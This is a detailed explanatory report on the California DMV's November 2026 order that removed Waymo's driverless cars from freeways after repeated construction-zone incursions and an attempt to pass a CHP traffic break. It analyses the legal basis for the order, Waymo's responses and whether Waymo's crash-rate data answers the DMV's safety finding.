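No regulator is known to have set its own conditions for Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo's California permit still included freeways, so the company did not need new permission from the DMV. NHTSA required eight quarterly reports on the recall, then three annual ones. Such reports track how many of the recalled products the manufacturer has fixed, and Waymo had already updated them all by the end of June. The reports would not have shown whether the updated cars were staying out of construction zones.

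Waymo then expanded its freeway service. Austin, which was not among the four regions in the May pause, had freeway rides by November. On 5 November, 99 days after Waymo began restoring freeway rides, starting in Phoenix, three Waymos with the DMV's permission to use the freeway entered a construction closure on Route 101.

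## The incidents of November 2026, the order and the nationwide pause

The incursion on Route 101 took place near Burlingame, a city just south of San Francisco's airport. News reports disagree about some of the dates that followed, partly because a video of the next incident and the DMV's order both became public days after the events. The DMV, Waymo and the earliest reports support this sequence:

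| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 5 November | Three Waymos enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| Friday 6 November | A Waymo tries to pass a CHP traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| Tuesday 10 November | A television station shares a video of the traffic break |
| Wednesday 11 November | The DMV's order takes effect, and Waymo stops selling freeway rides in every market |
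| Tuesday 17 November | A local newspaper reports the order, and the DMV and Waymo confirm it |

### Three cars on Route 101

The DMV told reporters the date and place of the Route 101 incident and the number of cars involved, and called the site an "active construction closure". It did not say whether the cars had passengers, how they entered or left the closure, or how close they came to workers.

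Those details would help explain the failure. The cars missed a sign if they entered by a closed ramp, as in Phoenix in April, or misjudged a boundary if they drove between cones, as in the Bay Area in May. If the three cars arrived some time apart, Waymo had a chance to redirect the later ones after the first went in.

The three cars were presumably running the software from the June recall or a later version. The update was supposed to keep cars out of closures like this one, but it did not do so on Route 101.

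A passenger's video of a Waymo speeding through construction cones shows a different incident. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, appears to treat the two as the same, but he dates the video to May.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The DMV and Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* date the second incident to 6 November. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, places it on Tuesday 10 November, the day the television station ABC7 shared the video, and Barmann dates it to early that week. Both writers probably mistook the date the video began to spread for the date of the incident.

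According to Potter, the CHP was holding back northbound traffic near John Daly Boulevard, close to San Francisco's southern boundary, while debris was on the freeway. Someone in the front row of waiting traffic filmed what happened, and the footage had more than 3.3 million views by 17 November.

Descriptions of the video agree that the Waymo tries to pass the patrol cars, one of them swerves into its path, and the Waymo does not get through. They differ over how aggressively it drove. Maxwell describes a car speeding past other traffic and coming dangerously close to a patrol car. Barmann writes that it "tried blasting past" two patrol cars in the fast lane and then quickly tried to go round the one that swerved. Potter describes a more cautious car, which edged towards a gap, hesitated and settled back into line. The writers may have emphasised different moments of the same clip.

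The difference affects what Waymo would need to fix. If the car approached at full speed, it may not have detected the traffic break at all, but if it edged forward and hesitated, it had probably detected the patrol cars and failed to identify that it had to stay behind them. Maxwell noticed that the Waymo used its turn signal, which suggests that it was treating the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. Barmann wondered whether Waymos recognise police cars only when their lights are flashing, a question Waymo has not publicly answered.

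The CHP had not commented when Maxwell's article appeared on 11 November. According to Potter, it later told NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo. It also said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident, before or afterwards. Potter found no report of a citation.

The officers had other ways to deal with a driverless car, but none suited a traffic break. Companies must now answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, but a car moving at 30 miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in that time. Officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area during an emergency, but the company has two minutes to comply.

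Since July, police have also been able to issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to a company whose car breaks a traffic law. As Maxwell explains, the company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer requests a priority review. No such notice is known in this case. The DMV may have learned of the incident from the CHP, Waymo or the video.

### What the DMV found

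The DMV found an imminent hazard because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. It added that the latest incursion had happened despite the measures taken after earlier ones, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

Seven cars entered closures on Bay Area freeways on 18 May and three did so on 5 November, a total of ten in less than six months. Waymo had kept its driverless cars off the freeways for more than five weeks of that period. The DMV did not cite the six incursions in Phoenix, which is outside its territory. Its case depended less on the total than on the problem's return after Waymo said it had improved the software.

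The DMV's finding concerned recurring entries into construction zones, and the agency did not give the traffic break as the reason for it. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the traffic break incident on Interstate 280 had also contributed to the order, but he did not explain how much. The construction zone entries would have supported the finding without that incident, which could not have supported it alone.

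Some coverage reversed the two. Barmann's headline and opening sentence attribute the order to the incident on Interstate 280. That is an easy conclusion to draw because millions of people had watched the video, and it had been shown on television the day before the order took effect. The publicity may have hurried the DMV, but the agency may equally have spent the days after 5 November getting information from Waymo. It has not described how it reached its decision.

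The traffic break seems to have influenced what the DMV now expects of Waymo. The company must show that its cars can respond safely to emergency vehicles as well as construction zones, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), an updated MyNewsLA report. Improving how the cars recognize closures will therefore not be enough to return them to the freeways.

### Six days before the order became public

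The San Francisco Business Times was the first to report the order, on 17 November, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and the DMV then gave its reasons to other news organisations. Paoletto cites an email the agency sent that day.

Reporters who were already writing about the traffic break seem not to have known that the DMV had acted. In her article, published on the afternoon of 11 November, Maxwell noted the DMV's new power to impose restrictions but did not mention that it had just restricted Waymo. Potter's first article, published early on 17 November, treated the video as an awkward encounter with police and did not mention the order either.

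The DMV has not publicly explained the gap, and the first reports of the order contain no criticism of it. Those reports also do not show whether the agency had planned to announce the order later, or would have announced it at all without the newspaper's report.

The silence probably made little difference to freeway safety. Waymo spokesperson Dana Gallagher said the company had complied with the order, Technopolis News reported, and Waymo says it stopped freeway rides in other states the same day. But for six days the public did not know that a regulator considered the service an imminent hazard. Passengers whose trips took longer had no official explanation, and outsiders could not question the DMV's reasons.

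Waymo could also have announced the restriction itself. In May it made its freeway pause public two days after its safety committee restricted freeway driving, but in November the news came out through the press.

### Waymo's first response

Waymo confirmed the restriction in a statement on 17 November and said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. It described the incidents on Route 101 as "recent freeway construction zone encounters" that "did not involve any injuries or collisions", and the DMV did not claim that there had been any. "Encounters" is a milder word than the DMV's "incursions", but Waymo did not deny that its cars had entered the closure.

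The DMV's finding concerned the danger to workers in the closure, which exists even if every car leaves without hitting anyone, while Waymo's statement was about the outcome. The DMV and Waymo therefore did not publicly disagree about what had happened on Route 101.

In the version that *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* quotes at length, Waymo's assurance applies only to Route 101, and Waymo does not mention the traffic break. ABC News reported the assurance as applying to both incidents. The broader claim is probably also true, since neither the CHP's account nor the descriptions of the video mention a collision or an injury on Interstate 280.

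Potter also quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and saying it "took public feedback seriously" while working on fixes. Neither phrase is in the longer statement, so they are weaker evidence of the company's position. The first phrase is hard to reconcile with the DMV's description of the incursions as recurring, although Waymo might mean that they were rare among all its freeway trips. To support that, Waymo would have to publish how many closures its cars had passed correctly since returning to freeways in the summer, a figure its statement did not include.

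### The pause in other states

Waymo voluntarily paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Technopolis News reported in its headline that California had ordered a nationwide halt, which the DMV had no power to do, but explained in the article that Waymo had extended the pause voluntarily. The article's summary also refers to a pause of freeway rides in all 15 cities where Waymo operates, but only five markets had freeway rides.

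Waymo began the pause on 11 November, the day the order took effect. A company spokesperson gave that date to the Associated Press, whose later dispatch ABC News published as *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Some reports suggest a later start. Potter, for example, wrote that the pause came "days after" the DMV's finding, perhaps because Waymo's decision became public only on 17 November. Waymo is the only source for the earlier date, but nobody has contradicted it. If the date is right, Waymo stopped the rides elsewhere without waiting for bad publicity.

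Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It had good reason to look beyond California, because its cars had made similar mistakes in Phoenix in April and a software fault would not be limited to one state. Working with the DMV on a safety problem while selling the same kind of ride in Arizona, Florida and Texas would also have been awkward, though Waymo did not mention this.

The exact scope of the pause is unclear. Waymo told the Associated Press that it had restricted "commercial freeway rides", but its longer statement referred to "freeway operations" in its other markets. The first wording is narrower and would still allow driverless cars to use freeways outside California with no paying passengers aboard, for instance on the way to a pickup.

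The main effect on passengers was slower travel. Losing freeway access affected Los Angeles riders more than it would have a year earlier, because Waymo's service area there had grown to include Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine, which many people would normally reach by freeway. Barmann reported that San Francisco riders would lose airport trips for the second time since Waymo began offering them in January.

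The pause also came as Waymo was preparing for much faster growth. According to Maxwell, Reuters reported in October that Waymo planned to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. Waymo confirmed the nationwide pause in November but did not say how long it would last.

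## The legal authority for the order and how it differs from a suspension

Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but in California the DMV withdrew Waymo's permission to offer them. The DMV could do this immediately because it had found an imminent hazard, a term defined in its 2026 rules. The same finding would also have allowed the DMV to suspend Waymo's permits, which would have stopped the driverless service on city streets too.

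### From the statute to the DMV's rules

The DMV's authority comes from section 38750, which the legislature added to the California Vehicle Code in 2012. Under the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a vehicle may drive itself on public roads only as that statute and the DMV's regulations permit.

Self-driving is illegal in California without a permit. The DMV could therefore bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by removing freeways from the company's permit, without creating a new ban. The permit requirement applies only while the automated system is driving, so a Waymo employee can still drive one of the cars on a freeway by hand.

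The statute sets some of the conditions for a permit, such as proof that the company can pay damages if its cars cause harm. The DMV must also give public notice of an application to run driverless cars commercially and wait at least 30 days before approving it. But it can restrict the same service immediately, without public notice, if it finds an imminent hazard.

The DMV's regulations contain its detailed powers to restrict, suspend and revoke permits. The DMV cites section 38750 as its authority for these regulations, along with section 1651, its general power to make rules. Article 3.7 covers testing (section numbers beginning with 227), and Article 3.8 covers deployment (section numbers beginning with 228). The November order restricted one testing permit and one deployment permit, so the DMV needed authority under both articles.

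### Ways to restrict a deployment permit

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* has two sections on taking away some or all of a company's permission. Section 228.22 covers only restrictions, while Section 228.24 covers restrictions, suspensions and revocations.

| Provision | What the DMV must decide | Notice | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 228.22(a) and (b) | The circumstances do not require a full suspension or revocation | Not specified | Restriction |
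| 228.22(c) | The company's "testing" on public roads poses an imminent hazard | None | Restriction |
| 228.24(a) | At least one of ten grounds applies | 30 days | Restriction, suspension or revocation |
| 228.24(b)(9) | Deployment under the permit poses an imminent hazard | None | Restriction, suspension or revocation |

Section 228.22(a) lets the DMV restrict a permit to "address or mitigate the precipitating issue" when it decides that the problem does not call for a full suspension or revocation. Section 228.22(b) lists examples: fewer cars, a smaller operational design domain, shorter hours, or a test driver or support worker in the car. The DMV can combine these measures or devise others.

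The DMV chose to reduce Waymo's operational design domain by road type. The other listed measures would have suited the problem less well. Putting fewer cars on the freeways would probably have reduced incursions, but each remaining car would have had the same weakness. Shorter hours would have helped only if road crews kept to a fixed timetable. The DMV could have barred Waymo only from Bay Area freeways, where all ten known California incursions happened, but the company's cars in Los Angeles would presumably make the same mistakes.

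Requiring a test driver in the car would have addressed the danger more directly, because the driver could steer away from the cones. But Waymo would then have needed a staff member in every taxi that used a freeway, and those rides would no longer have been driverless.

Section 228.22(a) does not specify which problems justify a restriction or how much notice the company should get. The most natural reading is that section 228.22 describes the available restrictions, while section 228.24 supplies the grounds and notice periods. If the DMV could impose any restriction without notice under section 228.22(a) alone, the 30-day notice that section 228.24(a) requires before a restriction would serve little purpose.

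### The 30-day route

Several of the ten grounds in section 228.24(a) concern paperwork and money, such as inadequate insurance, misleading information or a failure to answer the DMV's questions. Others apply when a federal or state agency has taken action against a commercial vehicle. The two that could have been relevant to Waymo are an unreasonable risk to the public and a failure to comply with the deployment rules.

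The notice period would have made this route slow. If the DMV had given notice on 11 November, the restriction could not have taken effect until 11 December. Waymo might have stopped its freeway rides voluntarily in the meantime, as it did in May, but the DMV could not have forced it to.

The DMV would also have had to decide which ground applied. It has not publicly accused Waymo of breaking a particular deployment rule. A finding of imminent hazard does not require a violation, so the DMV could act without first deciding whether Waymo had complied with every requirement.

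### Which provision the DMV used

The DMV's public statement gives its finding, but neither the statement nor the press reports name the section under which the DMV acted. The DMV does not appear to have published the order. The order's immediate effect and the words "imminent hazard" suggest that the DMV acted under section 228.22(c), section 228.24(b)(9) or both.

The difference could matter because section 228.22(c) is oddly worded. It is in the deployment article and concerns restrictions on a deployment permit, but its condition is that the company's "autonomous vehicle testing on public roads" poses an imminent hazard. The same article defines deployment as operation outside a testing programme, so a paid taxi ride is not testing.

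The wording is probably a drafting mistake. The matching rule for testing permits, section 227.46(c), contains almost the same phrase, and the DMV may have copied it without changing "testing" to "deployment". Read literally, section 228.22(c) would let the DMV restrict a company's commercial service only if there were a hazard in its test programme. That would be strange, since the DMV could deal with such a hazard by restricting the testing permit.

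Waymo could still argue that section 228.22(c) did not authorise an immediate restriction on its paid rides. That argument would probably not help it much, because section 228.24(b)(9) allows the DMV to impose an operational restriction at once if "deployment" under the company's permit poses an imminent hazard. The issues at a hearing are also limited to the grounds in section 228.24, so the DMV could rely on the deployment wording if Waymo contested the order.

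Section 228.24(a)(7), which covers unreasonable risk on the 30-day route, has the same problem because it also refers to testing. Section 228.24(b)(9) does not fill this gap, because it requires the DMV to show an imminent hazard, which is harder. The gap did not affect the November order, but a company facing a restriction over a less urgent danger in its commercial service would have a better argument than Waymo has, unless the DMV could also point to a rule the company had broken.

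### The matching rules for testing permits

The rules for testing permits are similar, but they differ in ways that gave the DMV less freedom in November. Section 227.46 lists essentially the same possible restrictions, and the DMV can apply them to the drivered testing permit, the driverless testing permit, or both.

Under section 227.48(c), the DMV "shall" immediately suspend, revoke or restrict a testing permit if it determines that the testing poses an imminent hazard. For a deployment permit, it "may" do so. Once the DMV had decided that Waymo's driverless freeway testing posed an imminent hazard, it had to act against the testing permit. It could choose how severely to act, but it could not wait for Waymo to fix the problem.

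The DMV ordinarily gives 15 days' notice before it suspends or revokes a testing permit, compared with 30 days for a deployment permit. The sentence that sets the 15-day period does not mention restrictions, so the DMV may be able to restrict a testing permit with less notice even when there is no imminent hazard.

Section 227.46(c) allows an immediate restriction "upon data, or evidence" of an imminent hazard, a safeguard that the deployment rules lack. During the rulemaking, Waymo asked for a similar requirement for every finding of imminent hazard, but the DMV did not adopt it generally. The phrase does not appear in section 227.48(c) or in the two deployment provisions on imminent hazards, which require only a determination by the DMV.

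The missing phrase probably made no difference in November. The DMV knew that three Waymo cars had been in a construction closure on a specific date, and Waymo did not dispute this. The omission would matter more if the DMV acted on a disputed video or an anonymous complaint.

### What "imminent hazard" means

Section 227.02 defines "imminent hazard" for both articles. One exists when a company's cars are operating in a way that creates a "substantial likelihood" that somebody may be severely injured, or that a severe injury may get worse, unless the DMV limits or stops the operations before it finishes investigating the risk.

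The DMV's definition of imminent danger depends on how long an investigation would take, whereas in everyday English the phrase means that harm is about to happen. If the DMV needed two months to establish why Waymo's cars kept entering closures, it would have to consider whether a severe injury was substantially likely during those two months, even if it did not expect one immediately.

The definition concerns future harm, so the DMV can act before anyone is hurt. It covers people outside the car, such as a road worker in a closed lane or a highway patrol officer, as well as passengers. Minor injuries and damaged cars, however frequent, meet the test only if they suggest that worse harm is likely.

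The definition includes exacerbating an existing injury. Cruise's 2023 collision would fit this part because another driver had hit the pedestrian before the Cruise car dragged her.

"Substantial likelihood" is the least precise part. The DMV did not attach a percentage or a number of incidents to it, and the word "may" adds uncertainty. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether the same incursions showed a substantial likelihood.

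The DMV uses a different standard, "unreasonable risk", for decisions that are not urgent:

| | Unreasonable risk | Imminent hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Accident, death, injury or the worsening of an injury | Severe injury or the worsening of a severe injury |
| Time limit | None | Harm may occur before an investigation is complete |
| Use in the deployment rules | Approving or refusing a permit, and acting against one with 30 days' notice | Acting against a permit at once |

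A fleet that often scraped parked cars could pose an unreasonable risk of accidents without being an imminent hazard. The DMV could refuse its operator a permit but would normally have to give notice before taking one away. A service that was substantially likely to cause severe injuries within weeks would presumably also pose an unreasonable risk.

### Did the incursions meet the definition?

The DMV has a good argument that they did. People on foot and stationary machinery were, or might have been, in the closures, and the cars could enter at freeway speed. Waymo had changed its software to prevent incursions, but they happened again. Until someone found out why, neither Waymo nor the DMV could be confident that the next car would stay out. Without the order, driverless cars would have kept passing freeway construction sites every day during an investigation.

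Waymo's best counterargument is that nobody had been hurt. Seven cars entered closures in the Bay Area in May and three in November, with no reported collisions. If an incursion were likely to cause a severe injury, one might have expected an injury by then.

Ten cases are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose one incursion in ten caused a severe injury, a rate most people would consider intolerable. If the incursions were independent, there would still be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of ten in a row without a severe injury. The lack of injuries is therefore compatible with either a serious danger or a much smaller one.

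The DMV has not made public how fast the cars were going during the November incursion or how long they stayed in the closure. Those details matter because a car that crept past the cones and stopped would be much less alarming than one that drove through the site at 60 miles per hour. The DMV may have this information, but it did not explain in its public statement how it judged the likelihood of an injury.

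The six days between the incursion on Route 101 and the order do not necessarily weaken the finding, because the definition sets no deadline for the DMV. The DMV can treat a hazard as imminent after several days of enquiries, as long as a severe injury is still substantially likely before it can finish investigating.

The definition may also help explain why the DMV did not issue an order in May. Waymo's safety committee had restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incursions. With the cars already off the freeways, the DMV would have struggled to show that a severe injury was likely without an order. In November, as far as is known, Waymo's driverless cars were still using the freeways until the day the order took effect.

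### Restriction and suspension compared

Under the DMV's rules, a suspension applies to a permit. Some reports used the term more loosely. Barmann wrote that the DMV had ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service, which fairly describes the effect on riders. Potter came closer to the legal position when he wrote that the DMV had "modified" the deployment permit by adding a freeway restriction.

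The table compares the two measures for a deployment permit.

| | Operational restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An imminent hazard or another listed ground, where the DMV decides that a full suspension is unnecessary | An imminent hazard or another listed ground |
| Notice | None for an imminent hazard; 30 days under section 228.24(a) | The same |
| What must stop | The part of the service that the DMV restricts | Deployment of the affected vehicles |
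| Does the permit stay valid? | Yes, within the new limits | No, until the DMV lifts the suspension |
| Passenger service | Continues within the new limits | Paid driverless rides under the permit stop |
| For Waymo | No driverless freeway driving in California | No driverless taxi service in California |

The last entry in the suspension column assumes the DMV would have suspended Waymo's deployment permit for the whole fleet. The DMV could suspend a permit for only some vehicles, but that would make little sense if all the cars had the same problem.

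Section 228.24(c), which sets out what must stop, is less clear than the table. After a suspension, revocation or restriction alike, the company must keep the affected cars from driving on public streets with the "affected autonomous technology feature" switched on until the DMV is satisfied. Someone could read this to mean that even a restriction requires Waymo to switch off its driving system on every public street, since the system that drove into the closures also drives the cars around San Francisco.

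The "affected" feature in Waymo's case is best understood as driverless driving on freeways. If it meant all of Waymo's driverless driving, every restriction would become a suspension, and the DMV clearly does not read it that way. Section 228.22(b) expressly allows the agency to limit a service by road type, hours or weather, which would be meaningless if the cars had to stop altogether. The DMV's definition of an automated driving system feature also refers to a particular operational design domain.

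Under Section 228.16, a deployment permit remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company surrenders it. A restriction is none of these, so Waymo has held a valid deployment permit throughout.

Waymo's permission from the CPUC to sell driverless rides depends on a valid DMV permit. Because its permit was still valid, Waymo could keep selling rides on city streets without a new CPUC decision. If the DMV had suspended the permit, Waymo would have lost the legal basis for those rides too.

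A restricted or suspended company must also tell the owners of the affected vehicles what the DMV has done and why. This protects people who have bought a self-driving car, but Waymo owns its taxis, so it had no outside owners to tell. Section 228.24 does not require a company to inform its passengers or the public, so Waymo could obey the order from 11 November without announcing it.

### Why the choice was the DMV's

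Section 228.24(b)(9) allows the DMV to restrict, suspend or revoke a permit on the same finding of imminent hazard, so the DMV did not need stronger evidence to suspend Waymo's permit than to restrict it. The definition of imminent hazard also refers to operations being "restricted or discontinued", which covers both partial and complete measures.

The rules give the DMV little guidance on choosing between a restriction and a suspension. Section 228.22(a) lets it use a restriction when the circumstances do not require a full suspension or revocation, but the section does not list factors for it to weigh. When the DMV announced the rules in April, it said a company whose cars enter an emergency zone after officials have told them to stay out might face restrictions or a suspension, "depending on the circumstances of the incident".

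The ban closely matched the DMV's finding against Waymo, which was about "driverless freeway operations". All the California incursions the agency cited had happened on freeways, as had the attempt to pass the traffic break. Stopping the city service would have deprived passengers of rides on roads where the DMV had not identified an imminent hazard.

There was also a case for suspending the permit. Waymo uses its automated driving system on city streets as well as freeways, and crews close lanes and police officers direct traffic by hand there too. A weakness in recognising cones or patrol cars might therefore also affect the cars on city streets. If the DMV had thought that the freeway incidents revealed a general failure to recognise closures, it could have suspended the permit while it investigated.

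The same mistake is less dangerous at the lower speeds of city streets, where a car also has more places to stop. This is probably the best justification for treating freeways and city streets differently, although the DMV has not publicly given it.

The order leaves Waymo's city service running, which implies that the DMV did not think the circumstances required it to stop everything, not that it found the service safe. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* quotes Waymo as saying that its service "continues to operate safely on surface streets", but that is the company's assessment. The DMV can still restrict the city service or suspend the permit if new evidence justifies it.

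Revocation was the harshest option, but it need not be permanent. Under section 228.24(c), the DMV can lift a revocation, suspension or restriction once the company has addressed the problem. A suspension and a revocation both stop the company's cars, so the difference between them may be mainly one of severity and reputation. A restriction is different in kind because the company can keep earning money from the rest of its service.

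If a driverless Waymo took a freeway despite the order, even by mistake, the DMV would also have a stronger reason to consider stopping the company's city service. The DMV can suspend a driverless testing permit for driving outside the operational design domain, and a deployment permit for failing to comply with the deployment rules.

### What the order left running

The order did not change Waymo's hours or service area, but it made some trips within that area much less practical. A trip from San Francisco to San Jose, if Waymo still offers it at all, now has to use city streets and other roads instead of freeways. Short trips across San Francisco may never have used a freeway.

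Airport trips show that riders can lose a freeway route without losing the destination. Barmann expected San Francisco riders to lose these trips, but Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026) described an in-app message to passengers who chose San Francisco International Airport: "This trip will take longer. Your route doesn't use the freeway."

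Judging by the message, passengers could still reach the airport by Waymo. Focal News is the only source for the message, and its article wrongly dates the order to 17 November, so the report needs some caution. But the message is consistent with the DMV's restriction, which closed the freeways to Waymo's driverless cars without prohibiting any destination. The company can serve an airport if it has permission to operate there and a suitable route on other roads.

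Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), published on 30 November, described Waymo's cars as still off "highways", meaning freeways. It also noted that experts had expected these roads to be the easiest for self-driving cars, but they now seemed to be the hardest. Freeways ordinarily have no crossings or oncoming traffic, but a closed lane or a line of patrol cars leaves a fast-moving car little time to correct a mistake.

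### Freeway testing with a specialist at the wheel

The reports seem to differ on whether Waymo may still test its system on California freeways with a person in the driver's seat. KQED wrote that the DMV had barred the company from "operating or testing its autonomous vehicles" there. Under the DMV's definitions, a test car is an autonomous vehicle even with somebody at the wheel, so KQED's wording, taken literally, would rule out that testing too.

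In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) described a ban on operating or testing "driverless cars" and added that Waymo was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Potter also reported the continued testing, but neither writer specified whether it was in California or only in other states.

The narrower description of the ban, as covering only driverless cars, is almost certainly right. The DMV could have restricted Waymo's permit for testing with a driver along with its other two permits, but it did not mention that permit to reporters. Its finding also referred to "driverless" freeway operations.

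The distinction has a practical reason. The DMV requires a test driver to watch the road, supervise the system and be able to take control immediately. If the car heads for a gap in a row of cones, the driver can brake or steer back into the open lane. An inattentive driver may react too late, but someone in the car is still responsible for preventing an incursion.

Waymo can therefore still test on California freeways with a specialist at the wheel, unless the unpublished order contains a condition that the DMV has not mentioned. It is less clear whether Waymo is doing so, because its statements about continued testing do not give a location.

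## Whether Waymo's crash record answers the DMV's finding

Waymo has good evidence that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. But this evidence does little to answer the DMV's finding, because it leaves out freeways and does not count incursions that end without a crash. The crash statistics are still the best evidence on Waymo's side, although Waymo did not mention them in its statement on the order, as reproduced in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways* (Torchinsky, 2026).

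### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's safety data. More than half of those miles were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The table compares the cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
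|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 180 instead of about 1,020) and 55 fewer serious ones (three instead of 58). The differences are too large for chance to explain. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it, so the results do not depend on judgements about fault.

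Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. These figures would be a strong answer if the DMV's concern were whether Waymo's cars generally endanger the public.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo has to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same trips. It starts with police crash records and state mileage data from the counties where it operates. It limits both to passenger vehicles, excludes freeways from both, and divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven.

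Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. Federal researchers estimate that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own, so the company raises the human injury rate to include the missing crashes. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile and a fleet that works mainly downtown should be compared with human drivers there.

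Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury rate for human drivers would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower. Waymo does not apply this correction to the figures for serious injuries.

The benchmark does not account for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, but a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

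### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The study used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024. It excluded duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes with a human driving, and events that were not crashes, which left 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles.

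Most of those were too minor to compare with police records, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. They compared Waymo's rate with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
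|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on two crashes, too few to show much.

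San Francisco is more informative because Waymo's advantage there was only 35%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the lower figure might reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The comparison area may also matter, because the IIHS researchers compared Waymo's cars, which mostly drove within San Francisco, with human drivers across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

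Waymo's cars seem to have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers in the San Francisco area, but how much lower is uncertain because estimates for humans vary widely. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's adjusted estimate is 6.71, more than five times as high. The rate for Waymo's cars is 0.67, about half the IIHS figure.

The study has other weaknesses. Judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the researchers relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

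David Harkey, the institute's president, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results showed the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

The criticism most relevant to the November order came from Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, who told ABC7 San Francisco that the study was too narrow because it left out cases in which the cars acted unsafely without hitting anything (*Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). His example was a traffic jam in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, but the same criticism applies to incursions.

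### How much of the record is about freeways

The IIHS comparison excludes freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period, so the researchers removed freeways from the figures for human drivers too. None of the 64 Waymo crashes happened on a road with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour.

Waymo's larger data set runs until June 2026, more than seven months after the company began selling freeway rides. But Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has "limited miles on freeways". It plans a separate freeway comparison once it has enough mileage. Waymo does not make clear whether its total of 271.3 million miles includes freeway driving, and it gives no separate figure for freeway miles.

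Waymo would need a lot of freeway driving to show that its cars have fewer serious crashes per mile there than human drivers do. If human drivers had serious crashes on freeways at the rate in Waymo's surface-street benchmark, 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 14 million freeway miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars did better. The real requirement is probably higher, because serious crashes are generally rarer per mile on freeways.

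The surface-street results may not carry over to freeways. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, about 390 were collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Together with the avoided pedestrian and cyclist crashes, these make up nearly two thirds of the total. Much of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from situations its cars would rarely meet on freeways, which ordinarily have no intersections, pedestrians or cyclists.

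Other results are more relevant to freeways. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes in which vehicles collided side to side, for instance when changing lanes, and 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These results give some reason to expect the cars to drive well on freeways in normal traffic, but they do not show whether a car will recognise a closed lane.

### Why crash totals miss incursions

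The DMV's case concerns one repeated mistake. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring, the company changed the software to prevent it, and three cars did it again in November.

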